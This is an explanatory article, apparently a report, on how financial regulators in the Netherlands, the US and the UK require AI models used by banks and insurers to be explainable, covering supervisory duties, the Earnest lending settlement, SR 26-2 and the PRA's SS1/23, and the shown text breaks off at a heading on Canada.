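# Requiring Explainable AI in Regulated Finance Without Prescribing the Type of System

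## What does it mean to require an explanation without choosing the system?

Explainable artificial intelligence (AI) in finance means that people can get a usable account of what an AI system does inside a bank, insurer or investment firm. These firms use AI to score loan applicants, flag suspicious payments, price insurance and handle claims. Regulators expect someone at the firm to be able to explain the results, but few rules specify how good the explanation must be. Lawmakers could address this by listing the systems a firm may use, or by letting the firm choose and requiring an explanation whatever it picks. The second approach is technology-neutral, meaning the rule sets out what a firm must achieve and applies to any technology.

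### Supervisors and their powers

A supervisor is a public authority that checks whether financial firms follow the rules and manage their risks. The Netherlands, where supervisors took up the question early, has two main ones. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the central bank, mainly checks whether firms are financially sound. The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) looks at how firms treat customers and behave on markets. The European Central Bank supervises the largest banks. Supervisors mostly enforce rules written by a regulator, which may be a parliament, a ministry or the European Union.

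A supervisor can publish guidance on what it expects, and it can examine a firm by requesting documents, interviewing staff and testing how a process works. Some activities need its approval first. For example, a bank must get permission before it calculates its required capital with its own model (a capital model). A supervisor can also impose sanctions. The AFM fined one firm 30,000 euros because, in its view, the firm had gone two years without an adequate policy for conducting its business with integrity. That case came before the Rotterdam district court (Rechtbank Rotterdam, 2023). In 2020 the same court upheld an order, backed by penalty payments, against an investment firm that had broken the rules on keeping assets separate. *Transparantie lastbesluit in kader van integere bedrijfsvoering* (Affourtit, 2021) discusses that ruling. The heaviest sanction is the loss of the licence,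 which the AFM has also used.

A firm breaks no law by departing from guidance, but it should expect questions at the next examination, since the supervisor's staff will probably use their own guidance to interpret a broadly worded statute. The main Dutch texts on explainability are discussion papers and exploratory studies, which have even less authority than guidance. The binding requirements come from general law that doesn't mention algorithms.

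### The systems on offer

A scorecard gives points for each characteristic of an applicant, say 40 for a permanent job and minus 25 for a missed payment, and compares the total with a cut-off. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, also weights and adds up the inputs, then turns the sum into a probability. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a small one fits on a page. A random forest combines many decision trees. Gradient boosting usually adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Anyone can read a single tree in either model, but reading five hundred and combining their answers is much harder.

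A neural network passes its inputs through layers of arithmetic, with each layer's output becoming the next layer's input. A "deep" network has many layers. A language model is a very large neural network that has learned from huge quantities of text to produce text.

*Artificial intelligence in the insurance sector*, a 2019 study by the supervisors AFM and DNB, uses "black box" for models whose builders find it very difficult or impossible to show how inputs lead to outcomes. It counts deep neural networks as black boxes, and random forests to a lesser extent, depending on how they are built. So a system's type only roughly predicts how hard it will be to explain.

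### Explainability and interpretability

Explainability is the extent to which a firm can explain a system's output to a human. An employee who tells a refused applicant that his existing debts counted most against him has explained an output, perhaps without knowing how the model works. Interpretability is the extent to which a human can understand the system's inner workings. A scorecard is interpretable if an analyst can follow every sum in it.

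Official bodies do not use the words consistently. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, found no commonly agreed definition of explainability and set several side by side:

| Body | What the definition covers | Who has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| US financial agencies, jointly | How an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs | Not stated |
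| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (US bank supervisor) | AI decision processes and their outcomes | Bank personnel |
| OECD (intergovernmental economic organisation) | How the system arrived at an outcome, in easy-to-understand information | People whom the outcome affects |
| Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, UK) | The workings of the model, in non-technical terms | Not stated, but the wording suggests non-specialists |
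| International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) | How the system makes decisions or predictions | Depends on the audience; supervisors and auditors need more technical detail than policyholders |

A lender could meet one of these definitions and fail another. A chart showing how each input changes the estimated chance of default fits the joint US wording, but it might be no use to a refused applicant, the person the OECD has in mind. The PRA's definition concerns how the model works, so it is closer to what others call interpretability.

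*Perspectives on Explainable AI in The Financial Sector*, a 2021 study by DNB, the AFM, three large Dutch banks and other partners, defines an explanation as one that a given stakeholder can understand and that addresses that stakeholder's concerns. But the study uses its terms inconsistently. Its introduction gives "interpretable AI" as another name for explainable AI, while the next chapter separates the two ideas.

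A firm can provide an explanation in two broad ways. It can choose an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow directly, such as a scorecard or a small decision tree. Or it can run a complex model and add a post hoc explanation, which uses a separate method to explain an output afterwards without exposing the model's inner workings. A well-known example is SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a result. In 2019 AFM and DNB pointed out that what post hoc explanations reveal often holds for only one combination of input and outcome, whereas the patterns in a "white box" are in principle visible for every input. Some researchers go further and ask whether firms should avoid opaque models altogether.

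Explanations also differ in scope. *General principles for the use of Artificial Intelligence in the financial sector* (van der Burgt, 2019), written for DNB, distinguishes global explanations, which show how inputs contribute to a model's outcomes in aggregate, from local ones, which show how an individual outcome responds to changes in the inputs. A global explanation might be that existing debt drives most refusals in a portfolio, while a local one might be that a particular applicant would have passed with 3,000 euros less debt. The risk manager mostly needs global explanations and the applicant local ones, and a firm can have either without the other.

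### Controlled business operations

The most directly relevant Dutch duty does not mention AI. Article 3:17 of the Financial Supervision Act obliges banks and insurers to organise themselves to safeguard "controlled and sound business operations" (*beheerste en integere bedrijfsvoering*, which the supervisors sometimes translate as "sound and ethical operational management"). The detailed rules under it cover integrity and the control of business processes, business risks, and financial and other risks that could affect the firm's soundness. Article 3:10 requires an adequate policy to the same end, and Article 3:18 makes the firm responsible for work it outsources. A policy rule in the official gazette, Staatscourant (2012), counts internal control, risk management, compliance, outsourcing and the careful treatment of customers as parts of controlled operations. In effect, the people who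 run a firm must know its processes and risks, manage them, and be able to check them.

A system that nobody can explain is hard to reconcile with that. If a lender's model turns down a thousand applicants a week and no employee can say why, the lender cannot easily tell a sensible pattern from a fault in a data feed, or predict what the model will do when interest rates jump. Its auditors have no reasoning to test. In 2019, AFM and DNB described a similar danger for insurers, saying that a firm whose models are hard to analyse intuitively may fail to grasp the patterns in them and lose control.

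Article 3:17 requires a firm to be in control, and explanation is only one way to achieve that. A firm can also check outputs, cap them, or compare them with those of a simpler model. The two supervisors found a black box more acceptable for sorting an insurer's post and email, because they thought output checks would let the insurer trace and fix defects. The article therefore puts the use of an unexplained system in question but does not settle whether it is allowed.

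A 2017 Dutch appeal ruling suggests that a supervisor can act on a general norm like this one without first publishing a checklist. The court held that the neighbouring Article 3:10 was sufficiently clear and knowable, and treated compliance as primarily the firm's own responsibility (annotated in Affourtit, 2017). The firm also had to prove its claim that documents DNB had not seen during its on-site examination already existed at the time. The case concerned integrity policy, so it does not settle how well a firm must understand its models.

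### Three ways to write the rule

A hypothetical lender scores consumer loans with a gradient-boosted model of five hundred trees. The model uses two hundred inputs from the application form, the credit bureau and the applicant's payment account. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default exceeds 8 per cent, and no employee looks at the file. The model identifies more future defaulters than the scorecard it replaced, and a post hoc method can list the inputs that weighed most in any refusal. The example is plausible, since one bank in the 2021 study had added a model fed with transaction data to its traditional loan approval. According to DNB, the combination led to fewer defaults.

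The regulator could **prescribe or ban system types**. If lenders could score consumers only with scorecards and small decision trees, this lender would have to stop using its model, however well it could explain its refusals. Such a rule is easy to supervise, because the supervisor only has to establish what type of system the lender uses. But a system's type is a poor guide to whether people can follow it. The lender could legally switch to a scorecard with two hundred heavily transformed inputs, which hardly anyone could follow either.

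The regulator could instead **define a sufficient explanation for each kind of system**. An explanation is sufficient if it serves its purpose and audience well enough for the supervisor to accept the use of the system. For models made of many decision trees, the regulator might demand a ranking of inputs across the whole portfolio, the four inputs that counted most in each refusal, and proof that the answers stay the same when the lender reruns the method. Our lender can check that list before it spends any money on the model, and can keep the model if it delivers every item. But the regulator then needs separate lists for neural networks and language models, and has to decide how to treat systems that combine different kinds. A lender might also deliver every item and still not understand why people who pay their rent late in the month score badly.

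Or it could **state a neutral duty and assess each case**. The law might require a lender to be able to explain its credit decisions well enough to control its lending and answer for it. The supervisor would then assess each system in its particular use. It might find the post hoc lists inadequate when the five-hundred-tree model rejects applicants without human involvement, but accept the same model as one input to a loan officer's decision. The drawback is that the lender may learn this only after building the model, and another examiner might have judged differently.

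Only a list of permitted system types takes the choice of system away from the firm. Setting a separate standard for each type leaves the firm free to choose, but what it must do then depends on its choice, so this approach is only loosely "neutral". Even a neutral duty can be strict enough to rule out some systems for some uses. AFM and DNB wrote in 2019 that a black box would "probably not be suitable" for automated decisions that directly affect the customer, but in the same passage they allowed black boxes to support fraud investigators or other models.

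### The Dutch debate, 2019 to 2024

DNB issued van der Burgt's principles on 25 July 2019 as a discussion paper of preliminary views, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *DNB publishes general principles for the use of AI in the financial sector* (2019). The seventeen principles fall under six headings: soundness, accountability, fairness, ethics, skills and transparency (SAFEST). Under the last principle, firms should advance the "traceability and explainability" of AI-driven decisions. Van der Burgt placed all the principles in the context of controlled and sound business operations and made them proportional, so the demands rise with a system's importance to customers or to the continuity of the business, and with how far it moves from description towards decision-making. A firm may prefer accuracy to explainability, provided it gives reasons, documents the choice and gets approval at the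 right level. Where a model's decisions remain opaque, experts in the business should periodically evaluate its outcomes.

The joint insurance study came out the same month, and the AFM referred to the same legal duty when announcing it. One of the study's ten "key considerations" is what degree of explainability is appropriate. The supervisors said firms can best consider this case by case, because technologies differ in how explainable they are and processes differ in how much explanation they need. They sketched three levels. Back-office work needs the least explanation. Pricing, customer acceptance and fraud detection need the most, including an account of which inputs mattered and what change in them would alter the result. Models for technical provisions (the money an insurer sets aside for future claims) and capital fall in between. For these models, a full black box that decides automatically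 would be undesirable in most cases, and explanation matters more for life insurance, where years pass before actual losses can show whether the estimates were right.

Neither of these 2019 texts quite identifies a missing framework for explainability, though later discussion sometimes treats them as if they did. Van der Burgt wrote that existing rules already cover many of the prerequisites for responsible AI, while "loopholes in regulation may exist". The insurance study left open how much explainability was required and reported that insurers found it unclear how to use AI without overstepping the law. In the 2021 study, DNB and its partners explicitly deplored the lack of a "solid and practical framework". Without one, they argued, firms struggle to understand their obligations, and supervisors struggle to interpret the existing rules and communicate what they expect. For consumer credit,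 for example, the AFM wanted all ten types of explanation on the researchers' list, from the reasons for a single outcome to the names of the people accountable. The participants were unsure whether some of this was explainability at all or just the information that supervisors ask for anyway.

Meanwhile, the Dutch Banking Association (NVB) had written in its *Response to the DNB discussion paper* (2019) that explainability requirements should be technology-neutral and that the use of AI should not increase them. It also wrote that, to allow machine learning in risk models, regulators should accept that such models cannot be as transparent and explainable as traditional ones. These requests conflict if every technology must meet the same standard, since a less explainable model would have to meet it too. They are compatible only if the required degree of explainability depends on the use,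 which is roughly what the supervisors had proposed.

*The impact of AI on the financial sector and supervision*, a 2024 joint report by AFM and DNB, takes the same general position. The standards are "technology-agnostic", so they also apply when a firm uses AI. The requirement for explainability becomes stricter as a firm's decisions depend more on AI and as the possible consequences for the firm and its customers become more serious. The two supervisors conceded that few rules were written specifically for AI and that general standards would need clarifying, preferably at European level. DNB was also examining how insurers use AI that year. The supervisors' interviews suggest that, in the meantime, the lack of clarity limits which models firms use. Some firms made little or no use of certain complex models because they did not know how supervisors would judge them, and several had ruled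 out black boxes on principle, though no general rule required this.

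## What can go wrong when a firm cannot explain a system it relies on?

Many firms already rely on AI that they only partly understand. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how UK firms treat customers. They surveyed 118 firms, 50 of them UK banks. Among firms using AI or planning to within three years, 46 per cent said they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used, and 34 per cent claimed a "complete understanding". The lack of full understanding was largely due to models bought from other companies, which firms understood less well than their own.

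The firms rated their own understanding, so a strict firm and an optimistic one could give different answers about the same system. But 81 per cent of the firms using AI said they used some explanation method, most often a ranking of inputs or SHAP, which implies that dozens of firms used these methods without claiming complete understanding.

When a firm cannot explain a system it relies on, it can struggle with every part of controlling its operations: identifying risks, assigning responsibility, running effective checks and stopping a process that goes wrong. Often, though, bad data or a weak control causes the damage, and the missing explanation mainly affects how soon anyone notices.

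### Errors that accuracy tests miss

A firm normally tests a model on past cases that it held back from training. Suppose a lender's old loan files include the number of phone calls between the bank and the customer. Staff made most of those calls after the borrower had fallen behind, so the model learns to associate many calls with default. It scores well in the test because the test files include the same late calls. But a new applicant has had no calls yet, so the model lacks its most useful input when the lender has to make a decision. Data scientists call this problem leakage. The accuracy test would not reveal it, but a list of the model's most influential inputs would show phone calls at the top, and a loan officer could explain what was wrong.

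An average can also hide errors. Say the lender tests its model on 10,000 past loans, of which 200 went to self-employed people whose income a faulty data feed records as zero. The model predicts repayment correctly for 93 per cent of the other borrowers but only 50 per cent of these. Its overall accuracy is 92.1 per cent, less than one point lower than it would be without the fault, and few people would investigate so small a drop. Once in use, the model turns down self-employed applicants who would have repaid, and the lender never finds out because it cannot observe repayment on loans it didn't make.

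AFM and DNB warned in 2024 that a model with a built-in error may keep repeating it even when the firm gives it better data. Their remedy was to monitor the output against standards and refine the model. That works less well in lending, where the firm sees outcomes only for the people the model accepted.

In the UK survey, 88 per cent of firms using AI reported tracking accuracy or closely related measures, but these checks may miss the faults described here. In both examples the data were bad, and the lack of an explanation hid the problem. The lender could also have found the second fault by testing accuracy separately for self-employed borrowers, but only if somebody had thought to check that group.

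### Discrimination through a proxy

A proxy is an input that stands in for a characteristic the firm may not use, as a postcode can for ethnicity. In a model with two hundred inputs, the proxy may be a combination of them, such as a prepaid phone, regular transfers abroad and rent paid late in the month, none of which looks suspicious alone. Leaving ethnicity or sex out of the data doesn't solve the problem. AFM and DNB cite a recruitment model at Amazon that learned, from past applications, to exclude women almost entirely.

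A US enforcement case shows how a lender can get into trouble when it cannot explain a system it relies on. Earnest Operations, a company that makes student loans, agreed in 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Attorney General of Massachusetts. She alleged that it had not done enough to keep its AI underwriting models from harming consumers who were not white or not US citizens (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest used the models to decide eligibility, terms and pricing, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* lists first the alleged use of the cohort default rate, which measures how often a college's former students default on their loans. With this input, two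 applicants with the same income and debts can get different scores because of where they studied. If Black and Hispanic students more often attend colleges with high default rates, the input will lower their scores more often.

The Earnest case is mostly about weak controls rather than a black box. The National Law Review reported allegations that the models and the processes for overriding them lacked appropriate oversight, and that Earnest had failed to assess them for discriminatory effects. The cohort default rate is an ordinary input that anyone with a list of the model's inputs could have questioned, and a lender can compare approval rates and prices between groups without explaining the model. If that comparison reveals a gap, the lender needs an explanation to find out which inputs cause it and whether it can justify using them.

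The allegations also went beyond AI. Orrick's *Massachusetts attorney general settles with student lender for $2.5M* (2025) mentions "arbitrary human-based loan assessments" and a "Knock-Out Rule" that automatically denied applications based on immigration status. The parties settled through an Assurance of Discontinuance, a formal undertaking used in place of a court order, so no court ruled on the facts. The settlement requires Earnest to maintain a detailed governance structure. Metrey (2025), in *No AI Law?*, stresses that the state relied on existing consumer-protection and fair-lending law. Those laws apply to loan officers and scorecards as well as AI models.

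### Conditions outside the training data

Between July 2022 and September 2023 the European Central Bank raised its deposit rate from minus 0.5 to 4 per cent. Suppose the lender with the five-hundred-tree model had trained it on loans from 2015 to 2021, when hardly any of its applicants paid more than 3 per cent on a mortgage. The trees take their thresholds from the training data, so the highest threshold for the mortgage rate might be 2.8 per cent. The model would then treat rates of 3 and 6 per cent identically, although the difference on a 300,000 euro mortgage is 9,000 euros of interest a year. It would still produce a precise-looking chance of default for both applicants.

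A small tree would have the same defect. But its last branch would cover every mortgage rate above 2.8 per cent, and an analyst reading it in 2022 could have foreseen the problem, whereas nobody reads the thresholds in five hundred trees. The lender could instead count how many new applicants fall outside the range of the training data, which doesn't require an explanation of the model. With two hundred inputs, though, this check would raise many alarms, and the lender would need to know which inputs the model depends on to tell which alarms matter.

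Range checks also fail when the inputs look normal but what they predict has changed. If a government support scheme kept restaurants in business during the training period, the model may have learned to treat restaurant owners as safe borrowers. After the scheme ends, their applications look the same, but they are more likely to default. The firm can anticipate this only if someone there knows how the model treats restaurant owners.

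Firms can at least watch results as they come in, but many do not seem to. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports on the next edition of the UK survey, published in October 2026. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 94 per cent had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards. Only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and about as many reviewed their systems periodically. A firm that has a policy but does neither lacks the working checks that controlled operations require.

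### Managers who cannot challenge an output

Suppose an insurer's fraud model scores a claim 87 out of 100, and anything above 80 counts as suspect. The claims handler sees nothing unusual in the file and no reasons for the score. She can either pay the claim on a hunch or refuse it without adding any judgment of her own. If the screen also showed that the customer had filed two claims within a month of increasing his cover, she could check this and might find that the second claim was a duplicate entry. She would then have grounds to overrule the score, and the insurer would learn about a fault in its records.

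Dutch firms told AFM and DNB that it was important to keep a "human in the loop", an employee who assesses the result before the firm uses it and remains responsible for it. UK firms also depend on people, reporting in 2024 that 55 per cent of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. An employee who cannot see the reasons for a result is formally responsible for it but has little basis for judging it.

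Some officials doubt that this kind of review is the right safeguard. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more. The explanation would then be for the executive in charge, who needs to know how the model behaves across all claims, where it tends to fail and when to stop it, more than why it flagged one file. In the 2024 survey, 72 per cent of firms made executive leadership accountable for AI uses, but most listed three or more accountable people or bodies, which could make it unclear who should act.

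Some firms lack even basic policies and controls for AI. The AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026) surveyed 323 fund managers, investment firms, traders and others in the first half of 2025. Of these, 26 per cent had no policy on employees' use of AI and were not developing one, and 35 per cent had no technical or procedural controls on employees' use of AI tools. At 73 per cent, all staff had free access to public generative AI, but only 28 per cent had a policy covering it. The AFM linked these findings to Article 4:14 of the Financial Supervision Act, which requires asset managers to have controlled business operations.

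The AFM also lists limited explainability among the problems asset managers run into, but these figures are about control. A better explanation of a language model does little to help a firm that doesn't know which employees are using it. The stakes may often have been modest, since the most common use was gathering information to support analysis and decisions. The answers are well over a year old, and habits may have changed.

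### Nobody left to do the work by hand

Suppose an insurer had forty claims assessors and, after three years of automation, has five, who handle the exceptions. Following a storm, its model starts rejecting valid claims for water damage. The board could switch the model off, but 800 claims arrive every day and each assessor can handle only 20, so the backlog would grow by 700 claims a day. The insurer may well decide to keep running a model it knows is faulty, because it has nothing to replace it with.

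Explanations help somewhat. Assessors who see the model's reasons can stay in practice by comparing them with their own judgement, and an insurer that knows which factors its model uses can build a temporary scorecard faster. But an insurer can cut just as many assessors with a fully transparent system, since the savings come from employing fewer people. Keeping enough assessors and rehearsing the fallback protects the insurer more directly.

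The evidence for this mechanism seems thinner than for the others. The AFM found that 56 per cent of the 170 asset managers using AI or planning to were training the staff responsible for it or preparing to do so. But that figure is about knowledge of AI, and doesn't show whether anyone could still do the underlying work without it.

### One supplier behind many firms

If twelve lenders buy the same fraud score, an update from the supplier could make all of them treat recently issued phone numbers as suspicious. Each lender would see slightly more refusals, which could easily be chance, but a student with a new phone number would be turned down by all twelve. If the lenders used twelve different models, their mistakes would differ and the student would probably find a loan somewhere.

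UK firms have come to depend more on outside suppliers, especially for the systems they consider most important:

| UK survey | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms responding | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI systems from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of systems that firms rate highly material | 35% | 53% |
| Share of the three largest cloud providers | 73% | 79% |

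As DIGIT notes, the Bank of England and the FCA cautioned that the respondents and the scope changed between editions, so part of the increase may reflect who answered. Still, 34 per cent of the 2026 respondents cited limited transparency into external AI systems as a major constraint on using them. Firms also rely more on a few model providers. In 2024 the three most-used accounted for 44 per cent of all the providers that firms named, up from 18 per cent in 2022.

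Of the asset managers in the Dutch study that used AI or planned to, 94 per cent relied on general-purpose models, and only 18 per cent had tailored models developed in-house. The AFM found no dominant developer among the firms that sell tailored models, so the concentration risk lies mainly with general-purpose models. The AFM's *Rapportage Financiële Stabiliteit* (2026), a report on financial stability, mentions dependence on a few service providers as one way in which AI makes the financial system more vulnerable. The Bank of England told a parliamentary committee the same year that its AI Consortium, a forum of public bodies and private firms, was working on concentration risks, including those from model suppliers.

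Explanation can't remove this risk. If the twelve lenders had all bought the same fully readable scorecard, they would still all have refused the student. But any of them could have spotted the rule about phone numbers and stopped using it, or at least known what to ask the supplier. Supervisors may find it hard to reach the supplier themselves.

### The cost of refusing an opaque model

A rule that everybody understands can do harm from its first day, even though a model that nobody can explain may lend sensibly for years. The Knock-Out Rule that Earnest allegedly used had one condition and one outcome, so anyone at the company could have explained it, but this did not by itself protect applicants. Simple rules can also do widespread harm, because a firm can apply them to every customer without reviewing each case. Human judgment is not a safe alternative either. AFM and DNB noted that people,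 unlike AI models, can be inconsistent when they assess risks, though a consistent model also repeats its errors.

Turning down a better model also does harm. Suppose a lender makes 100,000 loans a year, and 3 per cent of borrowers default under its scorecard but only 2.6 per cent under a model of five hundred trees. If it keeps the scorecard because it is easier to explain, it accepts 400 extra defaults a year. At 5,000 euros each, that is 2 million euros, and 400 households are left with a debt they can't repay. The figures are invented, but the direction is realistic, as the Dutch bank that cut defaults with transaction data found. Dutch firms told AFM and DNB that the riskier the activity, the more likely they were to choose a simple model, even where an advanced one gave better results. They may therefore be giving up accuracy where it matters most. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables*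 (2026), which summarises a Bank of England paper on discussions held in late 2025, reports that cautious risk departments and traditional ways of validating models were slowing the introduction of AI in UK firms.

EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* reports on a survey of 300 banking executives in 31 countries, 63 per cent of whom would consider less transparent AI if it performed better. FT Longitude carried out the survey in June and July 2026, and SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI, sponsored it. Choosing a less transparent model can be reasonable for a bank that monitors outputs closely, limits what the model may decide and can operate without it for a while. But only 18 per cent of the executives said their bank had fully operational, embedded governance processes for its AI models, so at least 45 per cent would consider a less transparent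 model without such processes in place.

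## Do bank and insurance rules say how much explanation is enough?

In 2021, DNB and its partners complained that the financial sector had no practical framework for explainability. They could have meant that no rule required firms to explain their AI, that firms had to explain it but could not tell how much explanation was enough, or that firms knew the required standard but had no accepted way to show they had met it. Lawmakers can create a duty to explain fairly quickly, but a method of proving compliance needs research and agreed tests.

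Firms seem to find the rules unclear. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the accounting firm EY and the Institute of International Finance, an industry association, in which explainability was the issue financial firms raised most often with supervisors when discussing AI.

### What the older guidelines imply

Supervisors wrote rules on model risk management long before they worried about AI. These rules cover how a firm inventories, tests, approves and monitors its models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six such documents from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. Only a couple mention explainability, but the reviewers argue that many of the other duties presuppose it.

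Boards and senior managers are responsible for the whole framework, and under many of the guidelines they should understand the models well enough to challenge them. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which checks the soundness of banks and insurers, expects a board to challenge the outputs of the most important models and to know the conditions under which those models perform acceptably (*Model risk management principles for banks*, 2023). If refusals of tenants rise by a third in March, a director at our lender should be able to find out why, and not only that the model is still 93 per cent accurate.

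The documentation must cover a model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations. The PRA's test is whether an independent expert could use the documents to understand how the model operates, identify its key assumptions and limitations, and replicate its results. Our lender can easily pass the replication part, because an outsider with the same code, data and settings can rebuild all five hundred trees exactly. But she may still not understand the model well enough to say what it assumes about people who pay their rent late.

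Validators, who must be independent of the people who built the model, judge whether it is conceptually sound. With a scorecard, they can check line by line that missed payments lower the score and that a longer employment record raises it. They cannot check a model this way when it has two hundred inputs spread over five hundred decision trees, so they need another account of how it uses its main inputs. The Canadian draft in the review went furthest on this point, saying that validators should make sure that the people concerned can understand the model.

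The same problem arises when firms monitor a model after launch. In their 2011 guidance, US regulators expected business units to be able to question a model's assumptions when its outputs did not seem to make sense. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates wants firms to check whether changes in the operating environment have affected a model's key assumptions. Both checks require someone at the firm to know the model's assumptions.

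An implied duty is weaker than an explicit one. Our lender could claim to understand its model because it has tested the model's performance in every region and income group. An examiner might disagree, and neither could cite a sentence in the rules that settles the matter.

The guidelines also set stricter requirements for riskier models, and they treat complexity as part of the risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that an opaque model used for an important purpose will therefore get a high risk rating, so explainability matters most for models that are hard to explain.

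The six documents disagree most about models bought from other companies. The 2011 US guidance let banks rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and watching the output. Japan's Financial Services Agency conceded that validators may have to work with the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, by contrast, said a firm must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model. This rule comes closest to setting a threshold. It is very strict, given how few UK firms claimed a complete understanding of their AI in 2024, and it doesn't say how a firm would demonstrate full understanding.

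### The American retreat

The oldest of the six documents is American and no longer applies. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued it in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017.

The OCC included guidance on AI in a 2021 handbook for its examiners. If a model's conceptual soundness was difficult to evaluate, someone had to determine whether its level of explainability was appropriate for its specific use. Examiners were also supposed to assess whether a bank considered explainability when it rated its models. Neither provision set a threshold for how much explanation was enough.

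The agencies withdrew both documents on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also rescinded a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The three agencies issued a replacement, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

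The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model more narrowly than SR 11-7 did. SR 11-7 covered quantitative methods that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into estimates. The new guidance covers only "complex" methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories. It excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. The five-hundred-tree model clearly still counts as a model. A scorecard that a statistician derived from old loans probably does too, though a bank could argue that it isn't "complex". A scorecard whose points a credit committee set by hand may not count.

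A rule like Earnest's alleged Knock-Out Rule would fall outside this guidance, though fair-lending law would still apply to it. The PRA, by contrast, says UK banks should consider applying the relevant parts of their model framework to a rule-based method that is complex and has a material effect on business decisions, even though it is not a model.

SR 26-2 also changes what validators may do when they cannot follow a model's theory. The agencies write that evaluating the theoretical construction may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. This is realistic, because gradient-boosted models are not derived from economic theory. But the wording presents interpretability measures and benchmarking as alternatives, and they provide different information. Suppose our lender runs the new model and its old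 scorecard on the same 10,000 applications, and the new model rejects 400 people whom the scorecard would have accepted. Benchmarking identifies the 400, but somebody still has to find out why the new model rejected them.

The agencies added that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". According to a footnote, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. So an examiner may no longer criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance on validating a credit model, but may do so if the bank manages the model so poorly that it amounts to an unsafe practice. This will often be easier to show after losses have appeared.

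Another footnote excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's general risk management and governance should determine the controls for these systems. Other kinds of AI remain covered, including the gradient-boosted trees and neural networks that lenders use to predict default. The agencies said they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. A later section covers what applies to generative and agentic AI in the meantime.

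This exclusion departs from technology neutrality. The guidance doesn't prescribe a type of system, but whether it applies depends on the type. Suppose a bank uses two systems to sort loan applications for review. A neural network that estimates the chance of default falls under SR 26-2. A language model that reads the same files and writes "high risk" or "low risk" does not, although the applicant experiences the same thing.

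### The UK: an optional factor in a risk rating

The PRA's principles (SS1/23) have applied since 17 May 2024. In its summary of *SS1/23* (2023), the PRA extends them to all models that inform business decisions, "regardless of technology". They are supervisory expectations rather than rules, and they cover only banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to use capital models. They exclude insurers, credit unions and UK branches of foreign banks. They would also exclude our lender, however opaque its credit decisions were, unless it had an approved capital model. In *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026), a set of minor amendments, the PRA clarified that firms need not meet these expectations to get such a model approved.

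The PRA defines explainability but gives it a modest role. Firms must rate each model's materiality and complexity, and the rating determines how thoroughly they validate and monitor it. When rating complexity, they "may also consider" measures of interpretability and explainability where necessary, particularly for new technology. The PRA's *PS6/23* (2023), its response to comments on the draft, leaves the choice of complexity factors to firms. No passage requires firms to stop using a model that is insufficiently explained, so a bank could decide that a model is hard to explain, put it in the top category, validate it every year and use it indefinitely.

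The PRA has since put more weight on explainability. In October 2025, it met 21 firms in two sessions to discuss AI under these principles (PRA, 2025). The slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (PRA, 2025), call explainability and interpretability "key factors" in determining complexity, which is stronger than the "may also consider" of the official text. They also report that some firms did not follow their own policies. For example, a policy might give every AI model at least a medium complexity rating while the firm's inventory listed such models as low. A model rated too low gets too little scrutiny, and in the UK the rating is the main place where explainability is considered.

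The slides also contain practical suggestions. A simpler technique may be more appropriate where AI improves performance only slightly. Checking a self-adjusting model every six months may be too infrequent. Firms should consider having an approved fallback model ready and, in extreme cases, a kill switch. These measures help a firm control a model it cannot fully explain. The PRA ended by asking the firms whether existing policies were sufficient and what further guidance they needed, so it evidently did not regard SS1/23 as its final guidance on AI.

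The FCA has relied on examples. In June, the trade publication FOW (2026) reported that the FCA was talking to firms about explainability, among other subjects, to prepare a publication on good and poor practice, and that it meant to keep its principles-based approach. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) followed in October, with examples from its supervisory work, its contacts with industry and the schemes in which firms test AI with its support. In the opinion piece *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. Examples can show a firm what the FCA liked elsewhere, but not whether a somewhat weaker explanation would also have passed.

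### Canada: the firm sets its own level

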